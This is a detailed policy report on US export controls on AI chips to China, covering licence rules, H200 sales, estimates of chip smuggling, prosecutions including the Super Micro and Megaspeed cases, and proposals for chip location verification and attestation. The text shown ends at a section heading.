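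NVIDIA still designs chips to fit the limits, which apply to each chip and don't restrict how many a company can buy. According to Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. For chips not meant for data centres, the limit is a TPP of 4,800. If the cards are just under that limit, 3 million of them have the same total arithmetic speed as about 900,000 H100s, which is more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Such cards generally lack fast links to one another, so they are much less useful for training, and NVIDIA may not deliver them all.

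### Destinations, owners and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first required licences for AI chips going to China. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to most countries in its groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Since then, a seller has also needed a licence, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A seller therefore needs a licence to ship to Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it does to ship to Alibaba in Hangzhou.

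Most of the world could still buy freely, so chips or computing power could reach China through third countries. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that varied by country.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
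|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries and partners, such as Japan, the UK and Taiwan | No limit on quantity |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Brazil | 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027 |
| Embargoed | D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

An allocation of 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, enough for two or three large data centres as of 2024. Small buyers could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on their country's allocation. Large cloud companies from the US and allied countries could apply for a general approval to build outside these allocations. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the US and allied countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of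 theirs in the US.

The Diffusion Rule was also the first US attempt to control model weights. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the developer kept them private. Developers could still publish the weights of any model, since an export licence has no effect on a file that is already public. BIS included weights because a company denied 100,000 chips could otherwise steal or buy the weights of a model someone else had trained.

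Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the changes, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. NVIDIA and other companies had objected to the paperwork and lost sales, while many friendly governments resented being in the middle group, which included Poland and Portugal even though both belong to NATO and the EU. BIS likewise cited the burden on companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries. Supporters of the rule thought a cap was the only reliable way to limit how much computing power China could reach through its neighbours. Without a cap, BIS would have to trace individual buyers.

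The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months without enforcement, and the promised replacement did not appear. Companies could not tell whether the provisions that had put earlier BIS guidance into law still applied. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the November 2026 rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule removes the control on model weights and most of the special exceptions, restores the older requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and keeps an exception for chips moving between factories.

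### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular buyer and use without a presumption either way. BIS moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit addresses the weakness that the H20 had exposed.

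The limits seem to be based on particular products. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, which puts it just within the limits. The B200 exceeds both limits.

The exporter also has to meet a series of conditions:

- **Supply:** the sale must not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
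- **Volume:** the TPP sent to China and Macau must not exceed half the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Testing:** an independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from every shipment against the specifications in the application.
- **Use:** neither the buyer nor anyone with remote access may be a military or blacklisted user.
- **Remote users:** the exporter must list any customers from China, Russia and six other countries who will rent the chips.

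The volume cap is based on American sales since the product's launch, so it grows with each sale. If NVIDIA had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have a cap of zero. BIS gave NVIDIA a reason to sell China the same chips it sells at home, a year or two later, instead of designing special ones. But each product has its own cap, so a company with several eligible chips can export more in total.

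Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. If TSMC or a packager sent an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, the presumption of denial would still apply, so the chips have to go to the United States first and then back across the Pacific to China. The presumption also applies to Chinese companies outside China. ByteDance has a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia, although American officials would find the Malaysian site easier to inspect.

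Some of the conditions are hard to check or apply. American officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, so they mostly depend on what the buyer tells them about who uses the chips. Another condition says that buyers that rent out computing must not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s.

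### The government's share and what reached China

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow H20 exports if NVIDIA handed over 15% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies, as Fortune (2025) reported, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licences. Later that month, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the payment into law. She thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if political problems were resolved. They were not, and H20 sales that quarter came to about $50 million, according to NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

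For the H200, the government raised its share to 25% and collected it as a tariff. It can tax the chips on arrival because they have to pass through the United States for testing. An import tariff is easier to defend legally than an export tax, although these chips enter the country only to be re-exported.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the sales were slow to begin. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under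 case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already passed the American controls.

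On 17 November Kress, interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation the week before, announced that NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. That is about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue that NVIDIA had forecast for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Kress also said that NVIDIA was no longer shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

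These figures are hard to reconcile. If $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. At a more realistic $25,000 to $35,000 each, the money would buy about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, which fits much better with reports that several companies received about 10,000 each. Either NVIDIA had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or Reuters's sources overstated its size. Either way, at the start of December the licences still existed but NVIDIA had no plans to use them. Harvey Jones, the chair of NVIDIA's board, acknowledged that national security was changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

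### Licences for five more countries

The day before Kress's announcement, BIS released the rule that took effect on 19 November. As well as controlling rented computing, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, the five countries that BIS considers prone to diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). The rule followed reports of Huang's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly passed NVIDIA chips worth more than $7.5 billion to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

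An exporter does not need a licence if it files certain reports and the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. Microsoft can therefore keep adding new chips to a data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French competitor nearby has to wait for BIS to decide on a licence. BIS presumably finds American companies easier to supervise and punish, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over competitors that have nothing to do with China.

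The five countries were all in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule, so the Trump administration has brought back part of the policy it dropped. The new version has no fixed allocations and requires licences for exports to far fewer countries. However, the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that those that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. A buyer in the Philippines or Vietnam has to consider these risks before committing to a site.

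Governments in the region mostly avoided a confrontation. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reported that Singapore was discussing the details with American officials and that Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely effects. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country was prepared and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. The regional head of Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, pointed out that the rule was still interim. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

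Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, at first told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that his ministry planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington explained the requirements. Within a week, investors and lenders were reassessing their risks (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026).

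On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a harder position, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This amounts to rejecting most of the five-country requirement, since it exempts American firms. But the requirement binds whoever ships the chips, whether or not Malaysia agrees, so Anwar cannot supply NVIDIA's chips to a Chinese or European investor even if he welcomes the investment.

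### The argument over selling older chips

Huang argued for years that the United States should sell China chips a generation behind the best. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 interview he called giving up that market a disservice to the country. Sales fund research and keep Chinese programmers working with NVIDIA's software instead of Huawei's. The B200 has more than twice the H200's TPP, so American developers would stay ahead.

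Licensed sales also compete with smuggling. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters's sources. That is over $100,000 a chip, several times the normal price, which gives smugglers a strong incentive to continue. A lawful shipment at least has a named buyer, a tested specification and a list of remote users.

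Opponents, including many in Congress, think that China's shortage of computing power is the main thing holding back its AI developers and that the United States should not relieve it. Although the H200 is old by American standards, it has twice the computing speed of Huawei's flagship for 2026, and far more Chinese software already runs on it. A developer can also make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, so quantity matters too. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong equal about 80% of Huawei's estimated output for the year. If all ten approved companies received 100,000 each, the total would exceed that output by a third.

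The dispute depends largely on whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's supply. Huang's case is strongest if it replaces one, since Huawei then loses a sale and a user. China's government has tried to prevent this. In July it reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. That policy limits imports mainly to training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and leaves Huawei the much larger inference market. Demand in China also exceeds what its foundries can make, so an imported chip is unlikely to leave a Chinese one unsold.

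This makes the commercial argument for the H200 weaker than it was for the A800 in 2022. The smuggling argument is stronger, but lawful sales will undercut smugglers only if Beijing lets the chips in, and they do not reduce demand for newer chips that cannot legally be sold to China. Servers with Blackwell chips were offered in China for more than 20 million yuan each.

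## Smuggled chips and ways to find them

Most of the restricted servers on China's unofficial market were first sold lawfully. A company outside China orders them from a server maker or distributor and promises to use them in its own data centre. It then passes some or all of them to another firm, which may pass them on again, until they reach a buyer in China. Each seller can claim that its customer looked legitimate. The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). American newspapers found between 70 and 100 dealers there in 2024.

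Smugglers mostly use two kinds of front company, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, buy fairly small lots from resellers. Cloud companies that do some real business buy large lots directly from manufacturers and send part of them to China. For *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records, and found that Chinese universities were also acquiring restricted chips.

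Smugglers use false paperwork to get the servers across borders. Malaysia reported in October 2026 that it had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips, which the shipper had declared as electric components. It had come from one Asian country and was bound for another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia had begun requiring a permit for such shipments in 2025, under American pressure.

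The buyers often look odd. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that in most of the known cases an obscure company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Buyers inside China can look just as unlikely. Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites show the AI developer Moonshot renting restricted servers from a drone distributor, which had got them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

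### How many chips get through

CNAS, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, have all published estimates of the total. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gave the SemiAnalysis figure on 12 November, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) set out some of the evidence for it three weeks later.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Central figure | Range |
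|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Simulation of two smuggling routes, extrapolating from known cases | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | Simulation based on known cases and on the resale market | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence) |
| Nanos and colleagues | Up to late 2026 | Comparison of chips shipped with chips installed outside China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

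An H100-equivalent is a unit of arithmetic speed, so a B200 counts as a little over two. The CNAS figure is a number of chips, regardless of their speed, and the SemiAnalysis figure is the power that chips draw.

CNAS built its model from reported cases. It guessed at quantities such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, gave each guess a range, and ran the model many times with random values from those ranges. As a check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock came to about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those claims unreliable. The model's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

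Epoch AI worked out the total in two ways. The first starts from chips that, according to prosecutors or journalists, left the lawful supply chain. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which the Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch AI then discounts the allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scales the result up for smuggling that nobody noticed. A rough version of the sum counts three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, then takes off a fifth for inaccurate reporting:

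(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

If journalists and officials detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median guess, the true total is about 610,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect four-fifths, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a similar range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI based its guess of this rate partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers are easier or harder to catch.

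The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two methods to get its published figure of 660,000, with a narrower range than either method gives alone. That range is probably too narrow, because the two methods share some of the same cases.

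Epoch AI's figure for 2024 alone, 169,000 chips, is close to the CNAS estimate. But Epoch AI took much of its model of the resale market from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A total far below 290,000 is harder to argue for, because many of the public allegations would have to be wrong.

The SemiAnalysis figure is in gigawatts, so comparing it with the others requires a conversion. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. A B200 server draws about 14.3 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 840,000 B200s, equivalent to 1.9 million H100s. If the figure includes cooling, all these numbers are somewhat lower. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts the total at up to 1.5 million chips. On any of these readings, the SemiAnalysis estimate is roughly twice Epoch AI's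 median or more, though it covers most of another year and leaves out the chips that NVIDIA designed for China.

SemiAnalysis shares its full model only with paying customers, but some of the supporting evidence is public. Exporting and importing countries both record the trade between them, so their figures should roughly match. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because a smuggler has to deceive customs officers in Malaysia but has little reason to do so in China, where the import is legal.

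Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch for Taiwan, where China's figure for server imports is 75 times Taiwan's figure for exports. Much of the gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts only in China's figure. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that need no licence. The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a machine with eight leading AI chips and far more than an ordinary server.

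Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents if all of them were B200s. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.2 million, close to the lower reading of 1.5 gigawatts. The two estimates are therefore roughly consistent, although both depend on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of two.

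Even by Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates arrived in 2025 equal nearly two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026.

### Prosecutions and the agency behind them

In the largest American case, prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, puts the value of the servers at $2.5 billion and says prosecutors did not name the company in the indictment (FDD, 2026). As Epoch AI reads the indictment,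 prosecutors claim that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone, and that the buyer sent most of the rest there too.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man to the case, a Chinese citizen who allegedly used his own companies to hide the real customers. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial, while the new defendant and one of the original defendants, a Taiwanese citizen, are fugitives.

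Smaller cases have moved faster. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling H100s and H200s. Based on the plea deal, 1,776 H100s are thought to have reached China. A month later, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that sent about 400 A100s to China through Janford Realtor, a firm that had never sold any property. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of NVIDIA's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged operation that Epoch AI estimates involved about 10,000 H100s.

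The Department of Justice (2026) reported that the American government had charged seventeen people in six smuggling investigations between President Trump's return to office and 17 November 2026, and that fines for export violations had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden years. Fines may deter some companies, but in the biggest case most of the servers had apparently gone before anyone was charged, and an American court cannot try people who stay in China.

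BIS has to find these cases with few people and little money. Its total budget was $191 million in 2025, and CNAS supported a White House request to raise it by 64%, to $313 million, the following year. Enforcement received about $55 million a year, less than half the $140 million that smugglers probably made in profit from three cases reported in the press. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth about 45 times the annual enforcement budget. CNAS found in 2023 that BIS had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia, where most of the known diversion would soon take place.

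Some proposals would make up for the shortage of investigators by paying for information. CNAS wants Congress to reward whistleblowers with a share of the fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, has done this since 2011, and its programme has led to penalties of at least $7 billion. Rewards should suit chip smuggling cases, since a large shipment involves warehouse staff, accountants and salespeople who can all see that something is wrong. CNAS also suggests that sellers notify BIS each time a restricted chip is exported or changes owner, so that investigators would know who last held a missing chip.

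BIS has instead relied on wider licence rules, including the November 2026 requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice and did not explain how much diversion the licences would stop beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would. The rule has had an effect, as NVIDIA told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. But the trade can move, and within three weeks of the rule Morales (2026) reported in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that smugglers were already looking for supplies elsewhere.

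### Megaspeed

Megaspeed shows how hard it is to find out where chips have gone, even when two governments and the manufacturer are looking for them. The company began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and took its present name in 2023. Its assets grew about ninety-fold during 2024 to almost $3 billion, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips worth $4.6 billion or more. It put many of them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. American officials suspected that it had also sent some of the chips to China.

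The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and Singapore opened its own in February 2025. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Singapore later decided it lacked the evidence to charge her, though it suspected she had played down her role in the company.

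Late in 2025 NVIDIA audited Megaspeed at the American government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Grunewald recounts that two of the eight data-centre operators NVIDIA claimed to have visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed servers. NVIDIA later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not published how many it found there, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing chips have all been found.

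The inquiry then moved to the Justice Department, which, by the official account, took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June inspection. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises a fuller account that unnamed officials gave the New York Times. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief lawyer wrote to the Commerce investigators about the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had allowed it. The investigators declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. The order of events doesn't show that NVIDIA's approach caused the move, though it has made some people suspicious. Commerce cannot bring criminal charges, so a serious smuggling case would normally end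 up with the Justice Department anyway.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It told the Associated Press in November 2026 that its business was lawful and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation. Public Trust Tracker found no public charges or court filings against it at the start of December. A week later, the new indictment in the Super Micro case linked Megaspeed to a prosecution for the first time. Prosecutors did not charge Megaspeed, but they allege that the fourth defendant placed server orders on behalf of Megaspeed and customers in China, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. Epoch AI's estimate treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case as separate, so some of the same chips may appear under both.

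In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted there was no evidence of chip diversion and pointed out that one of the company's largest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. He resigned on 12 November 2026 amid scrutiny of links to Megaspeed and returned to the post later that month. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The main dispute now is over how much smuggling there is and who should have to stop it.

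### Measuring where a chip is

If each of Megaspeed's chips had reported its position every month, NVIDIA would not have needed to search warehouses for 50,000 of them. Location verification relies on the speed of light rather than satellite navigation, because satellite signals do not reach the inside of a data centre and a cheap transmitter can fake them.

A trusted computer at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

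greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 km a second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look nearer. The random number prevents the chip from preparing its answer in advance.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit, so landmarks have to be fairly close to the chips they check. Using the speed in fibre would reduce the 1,500 km limit to 1,000 km, but a smuggler could then keep a chip somewhat beyond that limit without being detected by using a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the full speed of light.

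How well this works depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The same landmark can cover the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia. Bangkok is less than 850 km from China's southern border, so a chip there would have to answer within about 5 milliseconds, which should be feasible with a good connection. Taiwan is under 200 km from the mainland in places, so the method could hardly distinguish chips in Taiwan from chips on the mainland.

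A smuggled chip will not respond, so the method does not reveal where it is. But BIS or the manufacturer would learn which chips had stopped responding and who had bought them, and could block further sales to that buyer until it explained. Some unresponsive chips will be broken or disconnected, and others will be in secure facilities with no outside network. Those cases would need an inspection or an exemption.

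The method needs no new chips, and CNAS recommends adding it through software. It also suggests that BIS could require regular proof of location as a condition of export licences, without waiting for a new law. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built similar software, which could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The software was to come first to the Blackwell generation, as part of a service that also monitors temperature, power use and faults. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest company prove that it still has its chips, but a smuggler can leave it out. In November 2026, with the Megaspeed affair in the news, Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA was stepping up its tracking of chips in South-East Asia.

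The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version the same month. Restricted chips would need a way to verify their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The government would also study stronger measures. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues named two bills as being on the way, the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act, but did not include the Chip Security Act. The House has already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns rented computing.

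### Proving a chip's identity

Location checks depend on a signature made with the chip's secret key. If a smuggler could copy that key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Attestation, a chip's ability to prove what it is and what software it is running, is already in commercial use. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had it since the H100, with a unique key built into each chip, because banks and hospitals want proof that a rented machine is genuine before they send it private data. Its designers were not mainly trying to stop attacks by the chip's owner.

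Ansari argues that it is more realistic for governments to aim for chips that show evidence of tampering than to expect a chip that nobody can break into. An ordinary smuggler may have no laboratory, but a government can open chips and study them under a microscope. Nuclear inspectors also rely on evidence of tampering when they put seals on equipment, which a state can break but not easily without being noticed. Extracting a separate key from each of 50,000 chips is also a much bigger job for a smuggler than breaking into a single machine.

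Attestation would also improve physical inspection. Inspection is the oldest method and needs no research, but it takes staff, and people can deceive inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers for auditors to see. A replica cannot sign a random number, so an inspector with the right equipment could spot it at once.

Inspectors also don't have to check everything. Suppose they have a list of all the chips a company has bought and ask to see some at random. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance of picking n chips and finding every one of them is:

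chance of missing the problem = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, f would be 37%, and a sample of ten chips would reveal the problem 99% of the time. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding out. With attestation, they could easily check that many in a day, as long as they choose the chips and the company has no time to bring missing ones back. Getting the list is the hard part, which is one reason CNAS wants sellers to notify BIS of each transfer.

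### Switching chips off from a distance

A stronger measure would let someone limit or disable a chip after its sale. Ansari describes a chip containing up to 10,000 small security blocks, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. The chip's owner periodically receives a signed licence for a set amount of computing. The blocks count down this allowance and stop the chip when it runs out, so a smuggled chip would work only for a while. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and all 10,000 would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but they are spread over the whole chip with no protective shell.

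Another design puts a single supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure and passes all of the AI chip's instructions and data through it. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but if an attacker gets in, the whole system fails. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down. A cheaper option would adapt the counters the H100 already uses to record its operations. But engineers added those counters to find faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against someone determined to cheat.

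These designs are much less mature than location checks. Ansari classes chip-level metering as still needing research and development, and cites other researchers who found no working prototypes. The estimate of up to eight years for development and wide deployment applies to these designs. A manufacturer can also impose a milder sanction without new hardware, by refusing repairs and software updates to the owner of chips that fail a location check. This would inconvenience a smuggler's customer but would not stop the chips from running.

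### The objections

NVIDIA's strongest argument is that a secret entrance or an off switch in chips would help hackers and hostile governments, as its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025. Hospitals, banks and power companies run on the same chips, and anyone who stole the keys to an off switch could shut them all down at once. Reber compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read users' messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it within about a year.

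This is a good argument against remote disabling but a much weaker one against checking location. A chip that signs a random number does not have to accept commands or reveal anything about the work it is doing. Someone who stole a chip's key could lie about where that chip was but could not turn it off. Critics of the Chip Security Act reply that one requirement leads to another, and the bill does call for a study of further measures. Any new software on a chip can also contain mistakes that attackers exploit. But the risk from a small program that outsiders can inspect seems acceptable, because operators already install far more complicated management software on the same machines.

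The other main objection is that tracking could hurt sales, because customers may not want American chips that report their location to an American company. China has used this fear to discourage buyers. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain supposed security risks in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. If buyers elsewhere come to believe China's claims, Huawei could gain customers it would not have won on performance.

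For now few buyers have a good alternative. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, and a company that refused a location check would have to give up the best chips for ones with a fraction of the speed. That may change if China's output grows, so the objection will probably get stronger. Buyers can also lose out without location checks. After the November 2026 rule, an honest data-centre operator in Malaysia with no American parent has to wait for a licence, because BIS can't easily distinguish it from a smuggler. If the operator could prove every month that its chips were still in Malaysia, BIS would have less reason to restrict the whole country. If the Malaysian government did not trust NVIDIA or the United States to run the landmarks, a neutral organisation could run them.

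A location check cannot show who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia could answer every challenge on time while a customer in Hangzhou uses it remotely.

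## Renting restricted chips from abroad

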